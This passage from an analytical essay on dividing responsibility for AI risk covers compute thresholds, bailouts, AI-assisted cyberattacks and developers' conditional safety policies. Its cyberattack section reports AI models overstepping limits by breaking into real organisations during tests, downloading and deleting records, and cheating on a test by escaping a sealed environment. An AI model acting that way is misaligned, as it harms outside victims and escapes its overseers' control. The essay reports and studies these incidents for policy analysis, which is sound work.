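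Computing power is also a rough guide to danger. About 145,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could train Mehta's research agent in 60 days. If the world had 10 million such chips, that would be less than 1.5% of them, well below Jensen's threshold. A company can also fall back below the threshold while it grows. If it holds 600,000 of the 10 million chips, or 6%, and adds 300,000 while the world total doubles, its share falls to 4.5% and it leaves the regime with 50% more chips than it had before.

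Unlike the other rules, a limit on chip holdings would restrict how much any single company could contribute to systemic risk, but it would not restrict the total risk. Splitting one large company's chips among several rivals might even increase the pressure to skip tests, and the rivals' models could still share the same weaknesses.

Regulation could both help and hurt Jensen's interests. HedgeCo.Net notes that Bridgewater accepts that its proposed rules would apply to it, and that smoother adoption of AI could benefit its investments. Reuters reported that in July Jensen and his fellow investment chiefs told clients that regulation has a crucial role in preventing harm but could destabilise investment in AI by making returns lower or less certain.

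People's dependence on a company's AI systems might be a better measure of its importance than compute. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if a disruption to AI systems interrupts the food supply. If a company's duties grew with this dependence, they would be based on how many people need its systems and how well those people could manage without them.

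This can give a very different ranking from Mehta's. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP schedules deliveries for most of a country's supermarkets, with autonomy and reach of 0.5 each. Its ECAR is 2.5 × 10^24. The research agent with 400 users scores more than twelve times as much, even though most people would notice the loss of the delivery model sooner.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

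Another idea from finance is to have the industry fund its own regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. An AI version could pay specialists more than a government agency can and write technical rules faster than a legislature.

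It could also divide its costs among developers in proportion to their revenue, without measuring how much each contributes to risk. If its budget were $200 million and the industry's total revenue were $100 billion, a developer with $60 billion in revenue would pay $120 million, and one with $600 million would pay $1.2 million.

The AI body in this example would get 60% of its money from one company, which it would also have to inspect. FINRA, by contrast, has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can threaten its budget. The law also requires most brokers to join FINRA, which helps it cope with unhappy members. A voluntary AI body would not have that protection. Mehta's remedies for industry influence would help, especially public records of private meetings and waiting periods before officials can take jobs at the laboratories.

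As of early December 2026, Congress has not created such a body for AI. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, treats who would write and enforce federal rules as still undecided, with Democrats due to take control of both houses in January.

### Would a label imply a bailout?

Designating AI companies for safety reasons could also affect what happens if a large one runs out of money. In August 2026, Jeff Schmid asked whether the AI sector as a whole was becoming too big to fail. The Next Web reported that large technology companies had made nearly $2.4 trillion of AI spending commitments, and that trouble at one company could spread to the others through their investments in one another.

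Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to rule out a bailout in advance, but designating a developer as systemically important might make that harder if lenders take the designation as a promise of rescue. Suppose a designated developer has $100 billion of debt, and lenders accept an interest rate half a percentage point lower because they expect a rescue. The developer saves $500 million a year. If its new duties cost $300 million a year, designation gives it a net subsidy of $200 million and less reason to be careful with borrowed money.

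The rise in MetLife's shares suggested that this effect was smaller than the cost of the duties, and Bridgewater's July note also treats regulation mainly as a cost to investors. But MetLife was a solvent insurer when it won its case. A developer with enormous debts and uncertain revenue could value the hope of a rescue much more, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the comparison.

Governments can rescue a company without designating it as systemically important. The United States rescued AIG almost five years before designating it. Whether designation gives a company access to public support depends on the law. The Dodd-Frank Act gives a designated insurer no right to public money, but it lets the Federal Reserve lend to designated payment and clearing systems in unusual or urgent circumstances. A law designating AI companies could state that designation imposes duties and gives no access to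 public funds.

Such a statement would help, but lenders might not believe it. Congress can repeal a ban in a few days, and the Swiss government changed the rules for Credit Suisse over a weekend. Refusing a rescue is easier when essential services can keep running without one. Mehta adapts the "living wills" of large banks into plans for safely shutting down or retiring a dangerous model, which would also reveal who depends on it. A financial version could require a developer to show how hospitals and banks would keep access to its models for several months while its shareholders and lenders took their losses. It would also need rules on who may buy the models, because creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might be much worse at protecting them from theft.

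## Dividing responsibility for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Mehta's scores and the compute thresholds in the new laws are ways of guessing which models could do harm. By late 2026, models had done actual harm. They had broken into outside organisations during safety tests, and criminals and state-backed hackers were using models to break into many more. Everyone knows who developed the models in the test cases, but investigators of the attacks can often recognise the hacking software without being able to identify the model running it.

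### Intrusions during tests

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first of these test cases to become public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. The models were asked to break into a fictional company. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment. In one incident, the model downloaded a company's user data and deleted some records.

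Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. A similar case involving Google became public in September. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test, and reportedly took no information.

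The developers were easy to identify, but only once somebody had looked for the incidents. Anthropic reached two of its three victims in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public learned of Google's case from the *Wall Street Journal* about four months after it happened (TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*). Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January. After finding it in August, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as severe. A developer that doesn't keep or read such records would look better than Anthropic in any public count.

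Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It later set security requirements for outside testers and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its records and staff for an investigation. In a letter about Meta's case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

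### Replaying an accident

Courts often begin with the "but for" test, which a party meets if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. This is the same comparison used to calculate a marginal contribution, applied to a past event. In the Irregular cases, both the developer and the vendor meet the test, which is why Meta's and its vendor's shares added up to 200%.

Unlike economists studying a bank failure, investigators of AI accidents can restart the model partway through the run, change one thing and see what it does. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, then ran this kind of test. When its researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But when they made it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when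 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. If these figures held outside the simulation, which Anthropic doubts, using a newer model would lower the risk by 50 percentage points. Sealing the environment would lower it by 80, assuming that this eliminated the risk. These reductions add up to 130 points, but the original risk was only 80. The Shapley value assigns 25 points to the model's behaviour and 55 to the open connection.

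That split uses the newer models as the standard of good behaviour. If the standard is a model that always stops, either fix removes all 80 points and the split becomes 40 points each. So the experiment can provide the percentages, but someone still has to decide how well Mythos 5 should have behaved.

Sealing the test environment might not eliminate the risk, since OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given it internet access. Accidental internet access therefore can't be the whole explanation for these actions.

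Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This makes sense as a rule for prevention, because Irregular can take the same attitude and then both will check the environment. It doesn't work for compensation, since a victim who lost $1 million shouldn't collect $2 million.

Irregular was also involved in the incidents at all four developers, according to a report that Willison (2026) quotes. Most of the incidents therefore look like a correlated failure with a common supplier, although Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's case because its agent found its own way out. A regulator who examined each developer separately could easily have recorded four unrelated accidents.

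### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency attributes the rise to attackers' ability to combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Anybody can download an open model and run it on their own computer.

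Attack frameworks are hacking software that lets a language model plan and carry out most steps of a break-in with little human help. The best known is Artex, which its author published as a tool for testing one's own defences. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), links Artex to the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes an attack on customers of one backup service that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that such campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

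Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that attacks linked to Artex also hit Japanese financial institutions and became national scandals in Japan and South Korea. Microsoft said Chinese state-backed hackers had used Artex in the attack on the backup service.

It is hard to say how much AI added to the total number of attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise. Both could be true if reports arrive late, or if some attackers switched to AI for break-ins they would have carried out anyway.

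People can also blame AI for things it didn't do. The FBI issued its first Artex warning during a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) points out that no evidence has linked the outages to Artex.

### Who contributed to an attack

At least five kinds of people or companies can contribute to one of these break-ins:

| Contributor | What they did | If they alone had acted differently |
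|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Chose the victim and started the software | This attack would not have happened, but another group might have attacked |
| Author of the framework | Published the software | The attacker could have used a similar tool |
| Developer of an open model | Published a model that can run the attack | The attacker could have used another model |
| Reseller of access | Sold the use of a closed model | The attacker could have used an open model |
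| Victim | Left a known weakness unrepaired | This attack would probably have failed |

The NCSC says that good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack it has seen. By the but-for test, most victims therefore caused their own losses, and the software's author and the model's developer usually caused nothing. The test is a reasonable guide to where prevention is cheapest but a terrible guide to blame. An attacker is still to blame when the victim's security was poor, just as a burglar is still to blame when the window was unlocked.

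Greig reports that Li Puhua, whom the *Wall Street Journal* identified as Artex's author, denied any responsibility for crimes committed with it and took the code down in October. Copies and a commercial version were already circulating. The NCSC named five other frameworks and said that "different tools come and go". Each tool's author could therefore say, perhaps correctly, that attackers would have managed without it.

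Theft makes the reseller harder to place in the table. Amazon's investigators found attackers who stole other people's keys to AI models and used them to pay for the computing needed to steal more. The developer of a closed model would see requests coming from the account of a legitimate customer, who is also a victim.

### Connecting an attack to a model

The FBI's December warning lists traces that an attack using the Artex framework may leave in a victim's records, such as the framework's name. These traces can identify Artex but not necessarily the model behind it, because Artex can run on almost any model, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi. Attackers can also change the traces.

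Investigators learn more when they examine a computer that the attackers control, because its settings can show which model it uses. The FBI analysed such systems and found Chinese models on them most often, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and capable and have few visible safeguards. But the FBI's warning doesn't include the number of incidents (ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026)), and the attackers whom investigators find may not be typical, because careless groups are easier to find than skilled ones.

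If the attacker uses a closed model, the developer has a record of the requests. It can compare their timing with the victim's logs and check whether better safeguards would have stopped the attack. Anthropic ran this check on its test incidents and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June, would have blocked the three it studied most closely. Nobody keeps such a record when an attacker runs an open model on a private machine.

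Even a complete record of which model did what would measure how much each model was used, not how much it contributed. Suppose attackers use DeepSeek's models in 70% of attacks. If the models vanished tomorrow, most of those attackers might switch to Kimi within a day, and the number of attacks might fall by only 5%.

### Three developers and a harm of 90

Suppose models from developers A, B and C are all available to attackers, and the attacks cause 90 units of harm. The table shows how the division of responsibility depends on how the models combine. A developer's "last contribution" is the harm its model adds when the other two are already available, which is the amount the but-for test uses.

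| How the harm arises | Last contributions of A, B, C | Their sum | Shapley values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model is enough | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 30, 30, 30 |
| All three are necessary | 90, 90, 90 | 270 | 30, 30, 30 |
| A is necessary, together with B or C | 90, 0, 0 | 90 | 60, 15, 15 |

The top row is close to the situation with Artex. The attacker needs a model but doesn't much care which, so removing any one developer changes nothing and all three would be judged harmless. In the middle row, an attacker might use one model to find a way in, another to impersonate an employee and a third to sort the stolen files. Each developer could then have prevented the whole loss, so a court that charged each for the harm it could have prevented would collect three times the loss.

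The bottom row could describe a specialised model from A that finds flaws and general models from B and C that can each do the rest. Of the six orders in which the developers can arrive, A completes a working combination in four, and B and C do so in one each. A's share of the 90 is therefore 60, and B and C have 15 each. The last contributions also add up to 90 here, but a matching total doesn't show that the division is sensible. Dividing the loss this way would assign all of it to A and none to B or C, even though A's model could have done no harm without one of theirs.

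The Shapley value avoids these absurd totals, but each developer's share is 30 in both of the top two rows, which call for very different policies. If all three models are necessary, a regulator can prevent the whole harm by making any one developer add safeguards. If any one model is enough, safeguards at one developer achieve nothing, and the regulator has to make all three add them.

Real models also differ in quality. Suppose attackers always use the best model they can get, and would do 90 units of harm with A's, 60 with B's and 30 with C's. All three developers share responsibility equally for the first 30 units, A and B share the next 30 equally, and A alone is responsible for the last 30. The Shapley values are 55 for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. Removing A's model would now reduce the harm by only 30, and removing B's or C's would still change nothing.

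Developer A, which has the best model, could correctly argue that withholding it would remove only a third of this month's harm. But if B catches up next month, withholding A's model would no longer reduce the harm, and the same argument would excuse both developers.

### What the calculation needs

For three developers, someone has to estimate the harm under eight combinations of models: none, each one alone, each pair, and all three. Only one of these combinations actually existed, so the harm under the other seven can't be observed.

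Researchers could estimate how well one model can replace another in a cyberattack. They could run the same attack framework with different models against a copy of a company's network and record how often each succeeds, much as Anthropic reran its incident with newer models. The experiment wouldn't measure whether criminals would bother to switch models, how many would give up, or what the stolen data would be worth to them.

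The combination with no models matters because hackers did plenty of harm before they had AI. If they would have caused 50 of the 90 in harm anyway, only 40 is left to divide, and three interchangeable developers would each be responsible for about 13 instead of 30. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA, attack frameworks use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and on a larger scale.

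The but-for test is especially hard to apply when AI only helps attackers do more of what they could already do. Suppose a gang breaks into 5 companies a month by hand and 50 with an AI agent, always through weaknesses it could have exploited by hand. Any of the 50 might have been among the 5 attacked by hand, so no company can show that it would have been safe without AI. But 45 of the break-ins would not have happened. AI's effect on the total could be clear from the statistics even though nobody could prove it in a single case.

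### Better records

Existing incident records are a poor basis for dividing responsibility. The OECD's public monitor has two entries for Meta's accident, so anyone counting entries would count it twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, but OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists harm to property and disruption of operations. AI wrote both summaries.

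The reporting rules in the EU, California and New York put the duty on developers, but the developer of an open model may never learn of an attack that used it. Victims know what they lost but usually not which model was involved. The FBI wants to streamline reporting by victims, which would help most if their reports carried the same incident number as those from developers and investigators. A useful report would give the weakness, the framework, the loss, the model, and how the model was identified. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer for the model, because otherwise people will guess, probably naming a well-known one.

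Investigators could also publish how many attackers' systems they examined and which models they found on each, instead of saying only which were most common. Closed-model developers could report how many accounts they shut down for hacking and whether the same attackers soon reappeared. The data on reappearances would be some of the best evidence about switching, but developers have an interest in making their bans look effective, so an outside body would need to check it.

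Sudden changes in what attackers can get, such as Li Puhua's removal of Artex on 8 October, would also help. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and companies testing their own defences, so this isn't a count of attackers. The count suggests that taking the code down made little difference once copies existed, but it can't show how many of the autumn's attacks would have happened if Li had never published it.

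## Developers' safety policies that depend on what competitors do

When Li Puhua took the Artex code down, copies were already circulating and the attacks continued. A frontier developer that holds back a dangerous model can expect a similar result, because attackers and customers may use a competitor's instead. Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies, which describe the dangers a company will test for and the safeguards it will use. Anthropic published the first safety policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

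### What the policies promise

Anthropic used to promise restraint whatever its competitors did, with an exception. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The exception let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate ones.

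Anthropic dropped the general promise in Version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

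OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted conditional clauses earlier. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described that framework in May as still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 text, treats some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. The main conditions are:

| Company | Condition | What the company may do or promises to do |
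|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence that all close competitors have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| OpenAI | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It "may adjust" its own requirements |
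| Google DeepMind | Other developers do or don't adopt similar safeguards | Take this into account in deciding whether to adopt them itself |

OpenAI's clause also has conditions. The company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

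Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or that double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met it.

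The two promises leave a large gap. Suppose five developers are about to have highly capable models, and four of them have excellent safeguards. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't well ahead, and the second doesn't apply because the fifth developer is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that neither promise covers, but it doesn't commit to anything in those cases. It rewrote its policy partly out of fear that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", yet under the new policy one careless developer is enough to release it from its promise to delay.

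Conditional promises can work well when developers can see what their competitors are doing. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test, each did better by skipping the test, whatever the other did. If both make a binding promise to match the other, either both test and get 50 each or both skip and get 45 each, so both prefer to test. But a developer that can't observe its competitor's tests doesn't know whether its promise applies, and Anthropic admits it will often lack this information.

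### The risk a release adds

The policies also raise the question of which risk a company should count. Anthropic has to estimate the absolute risk from its models in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. If the risk from the whole industry is high, the company can still justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", which argues that its own systems pose relatively little risk given the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose.

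An added-risk standard of this kind is equivalent to a marginal-contribution standard. To use it, Anthropic requires itself to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must approve the report.

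These conditions make the reasoning easier to check. Regulators might reasonably want a similar requirement to publish it, since the EU doesn't make developers disclose such judgements. But Anthropic still estimates its own share, and much depends on how it interprets "unavoidably". Other developers' risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic this month, but over the next year they depend on what those developers, their governments and Anthropic itself do.

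### If others will go ahead anyway

The case for conditional restraint is that a developer can sometimes reduce risk more by staying in business than by stopping alone. Suppose four developers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years. If one stops, and the other three take over its customers and hire most of its researchers, the chance might fall only to 9.5%. If it instead stays in business and persuades the others to copy its safeguards, the chance might fall to 8%.

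Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that Anthropic shows careful practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers leads other developers to adopt them. As evidence, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

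The spread of safety policies to 11 other companies is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because outsiders can count the policies. It doesn't show whether the policies reduced risk, or how many companies would have written one anyway as laws began to require them. Influence can also lower standards. If competitors copied Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, some may also copy its decision to drop that promise.

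The largest uncertainty is how much a careful developer speeds up the others. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's presence speeds up its competitors enough to add 2 percentage points to the risk in the example, staying leaves the risk at 10% and stopping would have been slightly better. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's example draws others into both races, and that the deal is a poor one if even the industry's best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that a company can lead on safety from second place, and Amodei partly agrees.

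Nobody has measured either effect well, so a developer can reach almost any answer by choosing its estimates. This is more worrying because the people choosing the estimates also stand to gain from continuing development.

### How the baseline rises

Every developer can use the added-risk standard. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, take turns releasing models, and each accepts a release if it raises the existing yearly risk of catastrophe by no more than a tenth. The risk starts at 1%:

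| Release | Developer | Risk before | Risk added | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00% | 0.10 points | 1.10% |
| 2 | B | 1.10% | 0.11 points | 1.21% |
| 3 | C | 1.21% | 0.12 points | 1.33% |
| 12 | C | 2.85% | 0.29 points | 3.14% |
| 24 | C | 8.95% | 0.90 points | 9.85% |

Each release passes the test, but after 24 of them the risk is almost ten times what it was. Later releases are allowed to add more risk because the earlier ones raised the level developers compare themselves with. By the 24th release, C can add nine times as much risk as A did at the start and still truthfully say it has made things only slightly worse. A fixed limit of 2% would have stopped the eighth release.

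OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its competitor slows this process but doesn't prevent it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks 80. OpenAI could drop to 81 and still be more protective, while letting through 19 attempts instead of one. Its promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully may not help much, since attackers could already use the competitor's model. If another developer then releases a model that blocks 60, OpenAI could use the same reasoning to weaken its safeguards further.

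The standard makes sense for a developer that adds a weak model to a market full of stronger ones. That developer is probably doing little harm, and making it meet the same requirements as the leader would be wasteful. The standard becomes a problem when every developer measures itself against a total risk that includes the models it and the others released last year.

### A small chance of tipping the outcome

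In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan considered a very similar excuse from shoppers who buy factory-farmed chicken and say that one purchase can't affect how many birds a farm raises. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. If a shopper doesn't know where the count stands, the expected effect of buying one chicken is 1/25 × 25 = 1 more chicken ordered.

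The same arithmetic can apply to AI. Suppose every tenth release of a capable hacking model sets off a wave of attacks costing $10 billion, and no developer knows how close the next wave is. Each release has a one in ten chance of setting off a wave, so its expected cost is $1 billion. This is an equal share of the harm, even though nine out of ten developers will have made no difference.

The result depends heavily on what a developer knows about the others. In the earlier case, any one of three models lets attackers do 90 units of harm, so developer A's release makes a difference only if B and C both hold back. If each of them has an independent 50% chance of holding back, A's release has an expected harm of 0.25 × 90, or 22.5. If the chance is 10% each, the expected harm is 0.9. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each watches the others closely, A may be fairly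 sure that its release won't add to the harm.

But A's decision can change those chances. If B and C have promised to match their competitors' safeguards, A's restraint might raise the chance that each holds back from 10% to 50%. Holding back would then prevent an expected 22.5 units of harm instead of 0.9. An analysis that treats the other developers' risks as unavoidable leaves out this effect, which conditional promises are supposed to create.

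In a 2011 reply, Julia Nefsky objected to another part of Kagan's argument, his claim that when many acts together cause harm, one more act must make a difference at some point. Kagan reasoned that steps that each change nothing can't add up to a change. Nefsky answered that this doesn't follow if the harm has no sharp boundary. A heap of sand stops being a heap if every grain is removed, even though no single removal makes the difference. Without a tipping point, an act has no chance of reaching one, so that chance can't be used to calculate the act's expected harm.

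Nefsky's objection matters more for some AI risks than for others. Break-ins and stolen money can be counted, so a release either leads to another break-in or it doesn't. It is much harder to identify the release after which people could no longer trust a voice on the telephone, or after which a society depended too much on AI to manage without it. Nefsky (2017) later argued that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome is still open and might not happen partly because too few people act that way. On this view, a developer can have a reason to hold back even if its restraint will never decide the outcome.

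### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has no tipping point. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the victim's pain by too little to notice. By the end of the day, all the victims are in severe pain. The torturers then each press a button instead, which turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

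Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He counted as responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. When any one of three models is enough for an attack, that group includes all three developers, so none of them is excused because the other two models would have been enough.

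This is a strong reply to a developer that measures only its own added risk, but the comparison is harsh in that the torturers produce nothing of value, while AI models help people write software and find medicines. A developer also claims to do some good by taking part. A torturer might similarly keep pressing the button so that he can stay in the room and argue for a weaker current. If the others do turn it down, he may have done more good than by leaving. If the current keeps rising for years, he needs evidence beyond his good intentions that staying helps.

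### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development but gave few details of how it would work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

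In September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. Amodei treated the other two as steps no company could take alone, and noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

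The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial races make the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. A company in the lead does gain if everyone slows down, which is a reason to let someone else write the rule but doesn't make the rule a bad one.

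A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was clearly better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

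On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

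The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its pause commitment, but it didn't do so quietly, since Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its policy publicly and gave its reasons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz said he appreciated the company's honesty, even though he thought it was giving up on hard commitments.

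Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. The closest reply is Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. In it he defends the company's record, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. He wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which partly addresses the October criticism. He would also keep existing liability law, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault", though a company's fault needn't match how much its model added to the harm.

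The speed limit gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic thinks it can slow down alone. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead to dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because older models can continue the research in the meantime.

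Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay shows that a leading company can hold back alone even when this substantially reduces its lead, but not that it would do so for a year or if it were behind.

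### What one developer should do

Whether a developer should restrain itself alone depends mostly on whether others would cause the same harm in its place. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test, a developer that tested alone lost 15 but saved the public 35, because each untested model caused separate harm. If attackers could have switched to the other developer's untested model, the developer that tested would still have lost 15 but might have saved the public nothing.

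A single developer could have prevented many of the harms in 2026. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no competitor's model was about to do the same that week. A developer can't excuse its accidents, its poor security, or its decision to be the first to release a dangerous capability by saying that others will go ahead anyway. In these cases it has a duty to hold back regardless of what its competitors do, so its safety policy shouldn't make restraint conditional on theirs.

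If competitors already offer an equivalent model, a developer achieves much less by holding back alone, though it may still influence them. A developer that goes ahead for this reason has a stronger duty to support rules for everyone, because its justification is that no such rules exist. If it then lobbies against those rules, or for a federal law that overrides stricter state ones, it helps preserve the lack of rules that it uses as an excuse.

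Developers can easily promise to support common rules, so their promises should be specific enough for others to test. Anthropic could state now what evidence about a competitor's safeguards it would accept as "strong". Competitors would then know what to show to trigger Anthropic's promise to delay, and the evaluators working inside these companies could check whether they had shown it.

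## Sharing the cost without dividing the blame: bank failures, nuclear power and AI liability

Even good shared rules will sometimes fail to prevent a disaster, and then someone has to pay for it. Measuring each firm's share of the blame is only one way to divide the cost. After a bank failure in 2023, other American banks paid according to how much they had gained from the rescue. Owners of American nuclear reactors must contribute equally to the cost of one another's worst accidents. Courts also have rules for cases where several companies may be responsible and nobody can say how much harm each did.

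### Silicon Valley Bank

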